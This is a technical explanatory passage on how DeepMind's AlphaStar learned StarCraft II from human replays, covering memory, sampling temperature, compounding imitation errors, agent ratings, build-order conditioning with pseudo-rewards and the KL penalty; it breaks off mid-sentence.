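AlphaStar's network contains an LSTM, which carries information from one observation to the next. When Mathieu and colleagues compared designs, the agent with an LSTM won 70% of its games and the agent without memory won 84%, even though memory should help a player keep track of armies that have gone out of sight. An agent that used a transformer as memory won 85%, or 89% after twice as much training. Longer training did not help the agent without memory.

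The network without memory still received some information about the past, because the interface shows the last known state of the opponent's buildings. This may explain why it could manage without an LSTM, but not why adding one made it play worse, which surprised the researchers. The LSTM network was weaker despite its lower imitation loss, which means it predicted human actions better.

One possible explanation is that a network with memory relies too much on the player's most recent actions. These are a good guide to the next action in a recording, where a competent person chose them, but in a live match the agent chose them, and a network that has learned to continue a sequence will also continue a bad one. Consistent with this, Mathieu and colleagues left the location of the previous action out of the network's inputs because including it led to too much overfitting. They did not test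 the explanation directly.

#### Sampling temperature

The agent draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities. A setting called the *temperature*, $\beta$, can change these probabilities after training by raising each one to the power $1/\beta$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At $\beta=1$ nothing changes, and lower values shift probability toward the most likely actions. With $\beta=0.8$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07.

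Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the win rate of the ordinary imitation agent from 84% to 88%. The fine-tuned agent went from 90% to 95%. (The filtering experiment gave 89% for the same kind of agent.)

Lowering the temperature matters most for very unlikely actions. Suppose the policy makes a particular blunder with probability 0.001 at each decision and almost always makes one sensible choice instead. Over a match of 1,250 decisions, it blunders 1.25 times on average. At a temperature of 0.8, the probability falls to about 0.00018 and the average to 0.22 blunders per match. The lower temperature also makes unusual but good strategies rarer, so the best temperature for winning isn't necessarily the best for variety.

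### How small errors accumulate

Even rare blunders are a problem for a policy trained only to imitate, because its training examples come from situations that people reached through their own decisions. A mistake may lead the policy into a situation that no person in the dataset faced, where its predictions are less reliable. It is then more likely to make another mistake and move further from the training data. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two common names for this, *covariate shift* and *compounding error*.

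The length of a match makes the problem worse. Take a policy that makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon=0.0001$ at each decision, as long as it is in a familiar situation. A match has $T=1{,}250$ decisions. If the policy recovers immediately from every mistake, the expected number of bad decisions is

$$\varepsilon T=0.125.$$

In the worst case, it never recovers, so every decision after the first mistake is also bad. The expected number is then approximately

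$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\approx 78.$$

The approximation slightly overstates the total, which is exactly 75. In a match twice as long, the first policy would average 0.25 bad decisions, twice as many as before, and the second about 288, nearly four times as many. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (February 2019), Irpan cites the general form of this result, a worst-case loss proportional to $T^2\varepsilon$. He had not expected imitation to work at all in a game as long as StarCraft.

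*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes an example of this failure in a table game. A policy learned to move a peg and hit a ball from 80,000 time steps of human play. It learned to follow the ball and react when the ball changed direction. But whenever a collision pushed the peg into an area the human players had avoided, the policy could not recover, because the recordings contained no examples of how to leave that area. The peg then drifted to the edge of the board.

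In StarCraft II, a comparable failure might start when the agent misplaces a building and traps some of its own units. Experienced players rarely do this, so the replays would contain few examples of how to free trapped units. The agent might continue its usual build order and attack without half its army. This example is hypothetical, as Vinyals and colleagues did not publish an analysis of the supervised policy's mistakes.

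#### Why imitation worked anyway

AlphaStar's supervised policy was nonetheless good enough to beat most human players. Irpan suggests that the variety of the replays helped. Players of different abilities make different mistakes and have to deal with the consequences, so a large collection of their games includes examples of recovering from them. He had seen a similar effect when training robots to grasp objects, where data collected with slight random variation in the robot's movements produced much better policies.

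The 2023 filtering experiment fits this suggestion, since the agent that imitated only players above 6,000 MMR did worse than the one that imitated everyone above 3,500. It isn't strong evidence, because the first agent had far fewer games to learn from. Testing the idea would require comparing agents trained on equally large sets of games, one set by strong players and the other by players of mixed ability.

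The worst-case calculation is also too pessimistic for StarCraft. It assumes that one mistake ruins everything that follows, but a player who sends a unit to the wrong place can often call it back. The agent's opponents make mistakes too, so the agent can still win if its errors do less damage than theirs.

#### More data and corrective data

Researchers have since applied imitation to other games on a large scale. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models on more than 8,300 hours of human play and report that their best model plays a variety of 3D video games at a level competitive with people. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used 40,000 hours of publicly available video from more than 1,000 games. Most games don't provide replays like StarCraft II's, so the researchers extracted the players' actions from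 the videos automatically.

Both datasets are smaller than the StarCraft II dataset, which contains about 260,000 hours of matches in a single game. The hours in *NitroGen* are also spread very unevenly, and only 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each. These projects show that imitation alone can produce competent play in many kinds of game. They provide less evidence about long strategic matches, since action games and platformers make up much of the *NitroGen* data.

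More data does not always solve the problem of accumulating errors. A second experiment in *KlaskTron-IL* compared policies trained on between 80,000 and 5 million time steps of artificially generated play. The policy trained on the most data imitated the expert noticeably better, reacting more and touching the ball more often. However, it scored no better than the policy trained on the least data, and all the policies scored slightly below the expert. The network had only two layers of 64 units, so a larger one might have made better use of the data. But more examples can teach a policy to recover from errors only if they include situations that require recovery.

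DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects such examples deliberately. The partly trained policy plays, an expert indicates what it should have done in the situations it reached, and these corrections become new training data. The process repeats as the policy changes. Using DAgger for AlphaStar would have required strong players to correct thousands of decisions per match, over many rounds of training. Reinforcement learning also lets an agent practise in the situations its own mistakes create, but the agent learns from the result of the match and doesn't need an expert's corrections.

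## How strong the agent was from imitation alone

AlphaStar's supervised policy, trained only to imitate human replays, could already beat most people who play StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues tested it on Blizzard's official server, using one fine-tuned agent for each race. Each agent started on a new account without a rating and played 30 games. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose its opponents and updated its rating after every game, as it would for a person.

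| Race | MMR |
|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 |
| Protoss | 3,607 |
| Zerg | 3,544 |
| Average | 3,699 |

The average is above 84% of ranked players. As in the later test of the final agent, each agent played anonymously against volunteers and received no human strategy $z$. It played on only four of the seven current maps, because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and the agent had not trained on the other three. The server ran version 4.9.3 of the game, slightly newer than the versions in the training replays.

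### What 30 games can establish

Blizzard's rating model gives a rough idea of the error. Against evenly matched opponents, an agent's share of wins over 30 games has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091.$$

Near an even match, one MMR point changes the chance of winning by about 0.0007. The standard error of the rating is therefore about 0.091 / 0.0007 = 130 points, and a 95% interval extends about 255 points either way. Averaging the three agents' ratings reduces the standard error to about 75 points, which puts the average between roughly 3,550 and 3,850.

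These ratings are precise enough to show that imitation alone produced an agent well above the typical ranked player and more than 2,000 points below the final AlphaStar, but not to rank the three races. Terran's 340-point lead over Protoss is less than twice the standard error of the difference, and Protoss's 63-point lead over Zerg could easily be due to chance.

The calculation treats the rating as an estimate from 30 independent results. Blizzard's system adjusts a starting value after each game, so a new account's rating may not have settled after 30 games. For the final agent, the researchers calculated the rating that best fitted all the results together. They checked this method on Wünsch's latest 200 games and got 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 from Blizzard. The two methods agree closely for an established player, but the check doesn't cover new accounts.

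A weakness that rarely matters can also go unnoticed in 30 games. If a flaw made an agent lose one game in 20, it would cause no losses in about 21% of 30-game tests.

### The supervised agent of January 2019

An earlier supervised agent had won 95% of its games against the elite bot, according to DeepMind. DeepMind's announcement described the bot as "around gold level for a human player", which is easily misread as a description of the agent. The news site GamesBeat reported that DeepMind considered the agent equivalent to a Platinum player, one league above Gold and three below Grandmaster, the highest. A chart in the announcement puts the first supervised agents at around 3,000 MMR. This was DeepMind's own estimate, whereas the later ratings came from games against people on the server.

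The January agent, from the preliminary version of AlphaStar, had no camera and looser limits on its actions, and it played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. By October, AlphaStar could play all three races (DeepMind, 2019). The difference between 3,000 MMR in January and 3,607 for the later Protoss agent is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. The two agents did almost equally well against the elite bot, though, with win rates of 95% and 96%.

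### Bots and people as yardsticks

A win rate against a bot measures performance against one opponent, and it stops being informative once an agent nearly always wins, because an agent that wins 96% of its games can gain only four more percentage points. On the official server, a player who improves meets stronger opponents, so the player's win rate stays near 50% and the rating can keep rising with skill.

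People also use far more strategies than a bot. An agent may beat a bot by handling the same few attacks well, then lose to a person who tries something else. Because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in cycles, even a good rating may not predict the result of a particular pairing. In the component experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, the supervised policy's Elo rating was 333 points above the elite bot's. That lead implies a win rate of 70% to 80% by their two formulas, but supervised agents beat this bot in 87% of games before fine-tuning and 96% after it.

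Ratings from games between agents have a similar problem. In January 2019, DeepMind trained an agent that used the in-game camera, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and rated it above 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard. That was higher than DeepMind's estimate for Komincz, who then beat a prototype of this agent in an exhibition match. One match is weak evidence of relative strength, but it shows why the researchers needed games against people.

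### The effect of the camera

The camera made the game harder for the supervised agent, which lacked some details about opposing units outside its view, could place buildings only inside the view, and had to use actions to move the view. Without the camera, the agent received full information about every visible unit on the map. Vinyals and colleagues found that supervised agents beat the elite bot in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it.

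The fine-tuning experiment happened to produce the same two win rates, but it changed the training games rather than the interface. The researchers did not report a result for an agent with both changes, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up. The camera seems to matter less after reinforcement learning. In DeepMind's January experiment, the agent with a camera became almost as strong as the one without it.

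The researchers had the supervised agent play against itself under different caps on actions, and the cap they chose for AlphaStar made no difference to its performance, probably because a policy trained on human games acts at roughly human speed. DeepMind gave this as one reason the January agent averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional it played.

### The 2023 comparison

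Mathieu and colleagues later compared the AlphaStar agents with newer agents that had also learned from recordings. Every agent played the very hard bot and six reference agents on all ten maps in the dataset, with randomly chosen races. The researchers used the chess version of Elo and set the bot's rating at 1,000, so these ratings are on a different scale from those in the 2019 experiments.

| Agent | Elo | Robustness | Win rate against the bot |
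|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard bot | 1,000 | 3% | 50% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network for all races | 1,171 | 8% | 75% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network per race | 1,280 | 17% | 82% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, one network per race, fine-tuned | 1,545 | 44% | 94% |
| New imitation agent | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| New imitation agent, fine-tuned | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised | 1,425 | 30% | 92% |
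| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

All the new agents used one network for all three races, so the fairest comparison is between the new imitation agent and the first version of AlphaStar Supervised. The new agent leads by 209 points, which corresponds to winning about 77% of games between them. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the lead to better tuning, so AlphaStar's imitation method could have been improved without a new kind of training.

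The two actor-critic agents used *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from the results of recorded games without playing new ones. Their training started from an imitation policy and then favoured recorded actions that led to better positions than a value function had predicted. The "emphatic" version weighted these updates differently to keep training stable. MuZero Supervised learned to imitate people and to predict how the game would continue and who would win. The version with search used those predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

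The offline actor-critic agent did best against the bot, but the agent with search has the highest Elo rating. The fine-tuned imitation agent and the agent with search both beat the bot in 95% of games, so testing against the bot alone would not have shown the 93-point difference in their ratings.

#### Robustness

*Robustness* measures how an agent does against its hardest opponent. The paper defines it as one minus the agent's lowest win rate against any of the reference opponents, but the published scores make sense only if they are the lowest win rates themselves. Under the printed definition, AlphaStar Final would score 0% for winning every game, but the table gives it 100%. Individual results also fit this reading. The emphatic agent beat the all-race AlphaStar Supervised in 93% of games, close to the 92% implied by AlphaStar Supervised's score of 8%.

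On this reading, fine-tuning raised the race-specific AlphaStar agent's lowest win rate from 17% to 44%, while its win rate against the bot rose only from 82% to 94%. MuZero Supervised with search scored 50%, so no other reference agent won more than half its games against it. A reference agent cannot score much higher than 50%, because the test set includes the agent itself and it wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

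#### The gap to AlphaStar Final

AlphaStar Final's rating of 2,968 is much less precise than it looks. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the Elo formula gives no finite rating to an agent that wins every game. Taken literally, the rating implies only about one loss in 3,000 games against the best reference agent, so a few results could change it substantially. The table still shows that none of the agents that learned only from recordings came close to it. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of playing new games, because AlphaStar Final also used several orders of magnitude more computing power.

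### Why the imitator was weaker than most of its models

After imitation, AlphaStar's average rating was 3,699 MMR, above 84% of human players. All the games in its training data came from players above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. If both percentages describe the same population, the agent ranked above only about a quarter of the players eligible for its training data. The games for fine-tuning came from winners above 6,200 MMR, about 2,500 points higher than the agent's rating.

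One reason is that imitation blends many players, and the blend may be less consistent than any one player's plan. For example, in an opening with four linked decisions, half of all players might prepare an early attack while the other half invest in their economy. Either plan works if the player follows it at all four decisions, but mixing them leaves the player with too few soldiers to attack and too few workers to grow.

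Suppose that a policy chooses each option with probability 0.5 at every decision and takes no account of its earlier choices. It matches how often people make each choice, but it follows one plan all the way through in only

$$2\times0.5^4=12.5\%$$

of games. A policy that chooses a plan at the first decision and keeps to it is a better imitation. Its average loss over all four decisions is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.77 for the inconsistent policy.

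Training therefore rewards consistency, and AlphaStar's network can use its earlier actions to keep to a plan. But real matches contain many overlapping plans, and the recordings don't show why a player chose one. When the network cannot tell which plan a player is following, its best prediction is still a mixture.

The policy also imitates mistakes. One player may forget to build workers, and another may send the army through a dangerous passage. A policy trained on both players can make both mistakes, even if neither player would. These mistakes can compound into errors that no player in the dataset would have made.

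Blending many players' choices could in principle make an agent better than the average player. If most people make the right choice, an agent that always copied the majority would avoid the minority's mistakes. AlphaStar instead samples its actions at random, so it sometimes repeats those mistakes. Mathieu and colleagues got better results by lowering the sampling temperature, which is consistent with this.

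Their offline agents provide further evidence that imitation did not use all the useful information in the recordings. The imitation agent had a rating of 1,380, while the actor-critic agents reached 1,548 and 1,563 by also learning which recorded choices tended to lead to wins. This additional learning changed only their choices of action type and of the delay before the next action. Nobody has measured how much of AlphaStar's weakness came from blended plans, copied mistakes or errors that accumulated during a match.

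### The variety of its play

Learning from many players also gave the policy a wide repertoire. Vinyals and colleagues recorded what the Protoss agent built in a series of games against itself, and found that it could build every unit. The test did not measure how well the agent used each unit or whether its army suited the situation.

Reinforcement learning can improve even clumsy use of a unit, but training only to win could soon make the agent abandon any strategy that did badly at first.

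## Keeping strategies varied by conditioning on build orders

Reinforcement learning can also eliminate a good strategy when another one is slightly better. Suppose an agent plays opening A with probability $p$ and opening B otherwise, and that A wins 55% of matches and B wins 50%. Their average rewards are then $r_A=0.1$ and $r_B=0$. If a single parameter $x$ controls the choice, with $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$, raising $x$ changes the average reward at the rate

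$$p(1-p)(r_A-r_B).$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training pushes $p$ towards 1 for as long as A stays ahead. The agent soon rarely plays B. Both openings depend on the same network, so further training on A can erase what the network learned about B. If opponents later learn to counter A, the agent has no good opening to switch to.

To counteract this, AlphaStar's designers used the statistic $z$, which summarises one human game, to make the agent practise a range of human strategies.

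### What the statistic z contains

Vinyals and colleagues extracted $z$ from the replays. It has two parts:

- The *build order* lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player constructed, in sequence.
- The *cumulative statistics* record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. An upgrade is a researched improvement, such as stronger weapons. An effect is something like a storm that damages everything in an area.

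The statistic leaves out when the player attacked, what they scouted and how they controlled their army, so the policy has to supply all of that. The cumulative part also seems to record only whether something was present, not how many there were, because the researchers compare two games by counting the entries that differ.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes a smaller agent that researchers at Tencent modelled on AlphaStar. The agent's version of $z$ also includes the coordinates of each item in the build order. Location can define a strategy, as in a cannon rush, where a Protoss player builds defensive cannons beside the opponent's base and uses them to attack it.

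### Imitation with and without z

During imitation, the network received the $z$ of the game it was learning to predict, which helped it avoid blending plans. In the earlier example of four linked decisions, even a consistent policy had a loss of 0.69 nats, because the player's plan was unknown at the first decision. If $z$ identifies the plan, the loss can fall to zero.

Vinyals and colleagues set $z$ to zero 10% of the time, so the same network also learned to predict human actions without knowing the strategy. If it had always received a real $z$, a zero would have been an unfamiliar input, and the agent might have played badly without a strategy to follow.

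The best prediction without $z$ is an average of the predictions with $z$, weighted by how likely each $z$ is, given the match so far:

$$\pi(a\mid s,0)\approx\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z).$$

Suppose 70% of the human games that began like the current one were early attacks, in which 10% of players expanded at this point. The other 30% were economic games, in which 90% of players expanded. Without $z$, the policy should expand with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. With $z$, it should expand with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which strategy $z$ indicates.

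Han and colleagues tested their imitation agent with $z$ set to zero and with $z$ drawn from a set of 174 taken from human replays. It beat the elite bot in 90% of games in both cases. Following $z$ did not lower the agent's win rate against this bot, though a single bot is a limited test.

### Pseudo-rewards for following z

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's main agents either received a $z$ sampled at random from the human data or played without one and chose their own strategy. An agent with a $z$ could earn pseudo-rewards for following it, in addition to the reward for the match result.

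For the build order, the pseudo-reward depends on the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Here is a simplified example with five Protoss buildings instead of 20 items. The sampled order is Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus, Cybernetics Core, and the agent builds Pylon, Gateway, Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus. The two sequences line up as follows:

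| Sampled | Pylon | Gateway | – | Assimilator | Nexus | Cybernetics Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | Pylon | Gateway | Gateway | Assimilator | Nexus | – |

The agent added a Gateway and left out the Cybernetics Core, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing position by position would give three differences, because the extra Gateway shifts the Assimilator and the Nexus one place later.

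For the cumulative statistics, the researchers used the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two lists differ. In another simplified example, six entries show whether certain units, buildings and upgrades were present:

| | Zealot | Stalker | Carrier | Robotics Facility | Stargate | Blink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

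The lists 110100 and 100110 differ in the second and fifth positions, so the Hamming distance is 2. The human player built Stalkers and no Stargate, while the agent built a Stargate and no Stalkers. Both differences count equally, although adding a Stargate, which produces aircraft, may change the strategy more than leaving out one type of soldier.

Pseudo-rewards can give the agent feedback long before the match ends. Suppose it earns one point each time its edit distance from the sampled build order falls by one. In the example, the distance is 5 before the agent builds anything. It falls to 4 with the Pylon and 3 with the first Gateway, stays at 3 for the next two buildings, and falls to 2 with the Nexus, so the agent earns three points in the opening minutes.

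Each type of pseudo-reward was active with probability 25%. If there were two types and the researchers drew them independently, both would be inactive 56% of the time. Han and colleagues, who followed AlphaStar's configuration, list four types, for the build order, units, effects and upgrades. If the researchers drew these four independently, all four would be inactive 32% of the time. In either case, the main agents often played only to win.

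Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate value function for each pseudo-reward. One predicts the result of the match, while another might predict how closely the agent will follow the build order. The algorithm can then compare each reward with its own prediction. If an agent wins unexpectedly after departing from the build order in $z$, the match result is better than predicted, but the build-order reward is lower than predicted. The weights in the overall loss determine which counts for more.

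### How z keeps a weak strategy in practice

In the earlier example of ground units and aircraft, training made the agent give up aircraft because their average reward of −0.4 was below the forecast of 0. But AlphaStar's value function also receives $z$, so it can learn to forecast −0.4 when $z$ specifies aircraft. An average match with aircraft then no longer falls below the forecast, and the algorithm can reinforce whatever made some aircraft matches go better than others.

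Even with a better forecast, the agent could raise its average reward from −0.4 to 0 by ignoring $z$ and building ground units. To prevent this, the pseudo-rewards for following $z$ must average at least 0.4 more than those for ignoring it. The agent starts out following $z$ because it learned to do so from replays, and the KL penalty also discourages it from stopping. If these incentives last until the agent wins more than half its matches with aircraft, it can keep building them without extra reward.

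Some strategies are worth little until every part works. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, gives an example in his 2020 thesis. A Terran player scouts an opponent with weak air defences, constructs the necessary buildings, produces an aircraft called a Banshee and researches a cloak that makes it invisible. The player then has to attack, retreat and switch the cloak on and off at the right times. Choi argues that attempting this with any part missing is worse than not attempting it.

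The statistic $z$ can include the buildings, the Banshee and the cloak, so the agent can earn pseudo-rewards for them before any of its raids succeed. But $z$ doesn't cover the scouting or the raid itself, which the agent has to learn from replays or from the results of its matches.

Main agents often play one another, so varied instructions also give them more practice responding to unusual openings. In experiments on one match-up, adding $z$ raised AlphaStar's rating by 140 Elo.

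### Validation agents with fixed strategies

Vinyals and colleagues also used $z$ to create opponents for testing. They trained 17 *validation agents*, each with $z$ fixed to a hand-picked strategy, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. They trained these agents without exploiters and kept them out of the league, so the main agents never practised against them.

Each test consisted of 160 games. The researchers measured the share of validation agents that a main agent beat in more than 80 games, and this share rose over the 44 days of league training. The main agents were therefore getting better at handling specific human strategies, including those of opponents they had never played. The caption of the published chart reverses the winners and losers, but the axis label and the main text both show that the main agents were winning.

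The measure is coarse, because an evenly matched main agent would pass the 80-game threshold about 47% of the time by chance, and each validation agent accounts for almost six percentage points of the total. The main agents were also improving overall, which would have raised the share even if they had learned nothing about particular strategies. Their training used $z$ from human games, so they had probably seen similar openings, and the test provides little evidence of how they would handle a strategy that no person had played.

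### Matches against people

On the official server, AlphaStar used its unconditional policy, which plays without a $z$, so it could choose its own opening and change its plans after scouting the opponent. A randomly sampled $z$ would have given it a strategy before it had any information about the match.

However, the agent may still play a narrow range of strategies in these matches despite its varied training. After imitation, the unconditional policy roughly reproduces the mixture of strategies in the replays. Reinforcement learning can then concentrate it on the strategies that win most often, even if the agent can still play the others when given the right $z$.

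### Evidence on how much variety survived

Vinyals and colleagues tracked the average number of each unit that AlphaStar's Protoss agents built during league training. The exploiters quickly explored different combinations of units, while the main agents did not. Most of the visible variety therefore came from the exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses, even though the pseudo-rewards were for main agents. But averages can hide differences between matches. A main agent that built aircraft in one match out of five, in response to $z$, would have a steady average throughout training.

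Another experiment suggests that $z$ did not prevent forgetting by itself, and that agents also needed to play their past versions to remember how to beat them. An agent trained only against its current self reached 1,519 Elo, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played frozen past versions. But its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the other agent. The experiment tested the choice of opponents, and both agents apparently used human data in the same ways.

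Han and colleagues had more trouble when they tried to reproduce the method. They started with a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept getting stronger, but within five days the league had little strategic variety. $z$ also influenced the main agent less and less as training continued.

This would happen if the reward for winning outweighed the pseudo-rewards, because the agent would gradually learn the same high-reward response to every $z$. Han and colleagues mention two other causes. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg, which offers fewer new strategies to discover, and the agents did not explore enough. Their system used 288 graphics processors and had far less computing power than AlphaStar's. The result shows that conditioning on $z$ can fail in a smaller league, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened to AlphaStar.

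### Limits of a whole-game instruction

Conditioning a policy on a strategy can work for many problems, but someone has to decide what the summary of the strategy should contain. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of openings and units required knowledge of StarCraft. A different game would need a different summary and a way to measure how far play departs from it.

Another problem is that $z$ describes a complete game, including the player's responses to one opponent. Suppose a Protoss player scouts Mutalisks (flying Zerg units) and builds Phoenixes, aircraft that are good at fighting them. The player's $z$ then includes the Phoenixes, but not the Mutalisks that made them useful. An agent given this $z$ against an opponent with only ground troops can earn a pseudo-reward for building the wrong army.

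Following $z$ can therefore conflict with winning. Suppose an agent abandons its build order to defend against an early attack, and wins. The forecast match result was 0, so the win is 1 better than expected. The forecast edit distance was 2, but the agent finished with 6, which is 4 worse. If each edit reduces the reward by 0.1, the net effect is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and training encourages the defence. If each edit reduces it by 0.3, the net effect is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and training discourages the defence even though it won the match. Leaving the pseudo-rewards inactive most of the time reduces this conflict, but also weakens the incentive to practise unfamiliar strategies.

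Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a small version of AlphaStar. In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, they argue more broadly that using so much human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. The pseudo-rewards are an obvious example, because they reward the agent for reproducing what a person built. But Liu and colleagues did not test the claim by training an agent with less human data, and they report that their agent's final performance was not ideal. AlphaStar could also look for new strategies when it played without $z$, and its exploiters had no human strategy to follow.

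### Conditioning on rating or outcome

A policy can also be conditioned on the player's rating, as Mathieu and colleagues did. The rating controls the quality of play, whereas $z$ controls the strategy. Two players with the same rating may use completely different openings. The network has few examples of the best play, since only 2.3% of the recordings came from the set above 6,000 MMR. The paper's main experiments don't include an agent without the rating input, so they don't show how much the input helped.

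Mathieu and colleagues suggest two reasons why their agent seemed to ignore the outcome of the match. The first is that the outcome depends partly on an unpredictable opponent. A player may win with a poor opening because the opponent makes a worse mistake, and the network then learns to associate that opening with winning.

Their second reason is that this kind of training cannot do what researchers call *trajectory stitching*, which is combining the good parts of different games. One player might open well and lose through careless fighting, while another recovers from a bad opening and wins. The best policy would use the first player's opening and the second player's fighting, but a network that imitates winning games learns the second player's bad opening too.

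The outcome also carries very little information about individual actions. Ignoring draws, a match has two possible outcomes, so knowing the result can reduce the total imitation loss by at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats per match. Spread over 1,250 decisions, that is

$$\frac{0.69}{1{,}250}\approx0.00055\text{ nats per decision}.$$

The loss for the single action in the earlier Roach Warren example was 5.30 nats. Training therefore does little to make the network use the outcome. A build order can provide much more information about what a player will do. If each of the 20 items were an independent choice among five equally likely options, the build order would contain 20 ln 5 ≈ 32 nats, mostly about the opening.

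### Behavioural repertoires

Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, conditioned a StarCraft II policy on the composition of the player's army. For each of 7,777 replays of Terran against Zerg, they calculated what share of the Terran army belonged to each of 15 unit types. They then reduced these 15 numbers to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which the data vary most. Games with similar armies therefore had similar coordinates.

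The policy received these coordinates along with the state of the game, and it learned to predict what the player would build next. Hand-written programs controlled the units. To request a style of play, the researchers gave the policy the coordinates of a group of similar human games. They compared it with separate policies that each learned from only one such group. Each policy played 100 games against the easy built-in Zerg bot:

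| Typical army at these coordinates | Wins, one conditioned policy | Wins, policy trained on one group | Replays in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellions and Cyclones, used in early attacks | 27 | 3 | 189 |
| Marines only | 76 | 7 | 74 |
| Many Marines with Siege Tanks | 47 | 18 | 149 |
| Fewer Marines and more Widow Mines | 16 | 0 | 97 |

A policy trained by ordinary imitation of all the replays won 41 games. The conditioned policy won 76 with the Marine coordinates, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The same network built an average of 81 Marines per game with these coordinates, but only two with the Hellion coordinates.

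The policies trained on one group of replays usually matched the requested army more closely than the conditioned policy did, but they won far fewer games. Justesen and colleagues think these policies had too few examples to cope with unfamiliar situations. The conditioned policy could learn general skills from all 7,777 replays, just as AlphaStar's network could from all of its own.

The extra input changed the policy's behaviour, but the researchers found no significant difference in prediction accuracy, which was 48.2% with the coordinates and 48.1% without them. A network can evidently learn to use an input that does little to reduce the imitation loss, so the small amount of information in a match result may not fully explain why Mathieu and colleagues' agent ignored that result.

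Justesen and colleagues also let the bot change its strategy between games. An algorithm called UCB1 chose among the four sets of coordinates by picking the one with the highest value of

$$\bar X_j+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar X_j$ is the win rate with option $j$, $n_j$ is how often the bot has tried it, $t$ is the total number of games and $C$ controls how much the bot experiments. The second term is larger for options that the bot has rarely tried. Over 100 games, the bot chose the Marine strategy 59 times and won 61 games in total. That was more than ordinary imitation won, but fewer than the 76 wins from using the Marine strategy every time, because the bot had to spend games testing the alternatives.

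These results come from games on one map against a weak opponent, and the researchers describe their bot as very simple. They did not use reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether the different styles would persist during such training. They suggested using such a policy to create a varied starting population for a league like AlphaStar's.

Han and colleagues did something similar when $z$ lost its influence in their own league. They fine-tuned six copies of their general imitation policy, each on games with a particular unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or an early worker attack. Because the copies started from the general policy, they did not have to learn the whole game from a small set of replays. New exploiters started from these copies and trained against the main agent. Han and colleagues report that the new league produced a wider range of units and strategies.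 But they also added other kinds of exploiters and hand-written rules for responding to certain enemy units, so the specialised starting policies may account for only part of the improvement.

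## Penalising departures from the human policy during reinforcement learning

AlphaStar's KL penalty covers what to build and also the choices that the statistic $z$ leaves out, such as scouting and fighting. Throughout reinforcement learning, the training program compares the agent's action probabilities with those of the supervised policy and penalises any difference. Vinyals and colleagues applied the penalty to both exploiters and main agents. In their experiments on one match-up, adding it raised the agent's rating by 380 Elo.

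### How one training update works

DeepMind started every agent in the league from supervised parameters, without reusing agents from earlier experiments. The training program also keeps a frozen copy of the supervised policy. At first the learning agent and the frozen copy are identical, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Each update then works as follows:

1. Copies of the learner play matches and record the situations they reach, the actions they take, the probabilities of those actions and the rewards.
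2. The learner calculates its current action probabilities in the recorded situations and forecasts the rewards.
3. The frozen policy calculates its own action probabilities in the same situations.
4. The program combines the reward terms with the divergence between the two policies, and adjusts the learner's parameters to reduce the total loss. The frozen policy does not change.

During imitation, the network trained on situations that people had reached, whereas the KL penalty is computed on situations from the learner's own matches, including those that follow its mistakes. This resembles DAgger, except that the frozen policy replaces the expert. The frozen policy can provide probabilities for thousands of decisions per match without human effort, but it is a much weaker guide than a professional player.

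The program cannot add up the divergence over all 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions, but it can calculate it one argument at a time. In the earlier example, the supervised policy expanded with probability 0.8 and attacked with probability 0.2, while the learner did each half the time. That choice contributes 0.223 nats. Suppose the two policies also differ by 0.1 nats in where they expand and by 0.4 nats in where they attack. Weighted by the learner's probabilities, the divergence for the whole action is

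$$0.223+0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.473\text{ nats}.$$

The result also depends on whether both policies receive the same $z$. In an earlier example, people expanded 90% of the time in economic games and 34% of the time overall. Suppose a learner given an economic $z$ also expands 90% of the time. Its divergence from a frozen policy given the same $z$ is zero. If the frozen policy doesn't receive $z$, the divergence is 0.69 nats, and the penalty would discourage the learner from following the strategy that the pseudo-rewards encourage.

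### The combined loss

Vinyals and colleagues describe the overall loss as a weighted sum. In symbols, it can be written as

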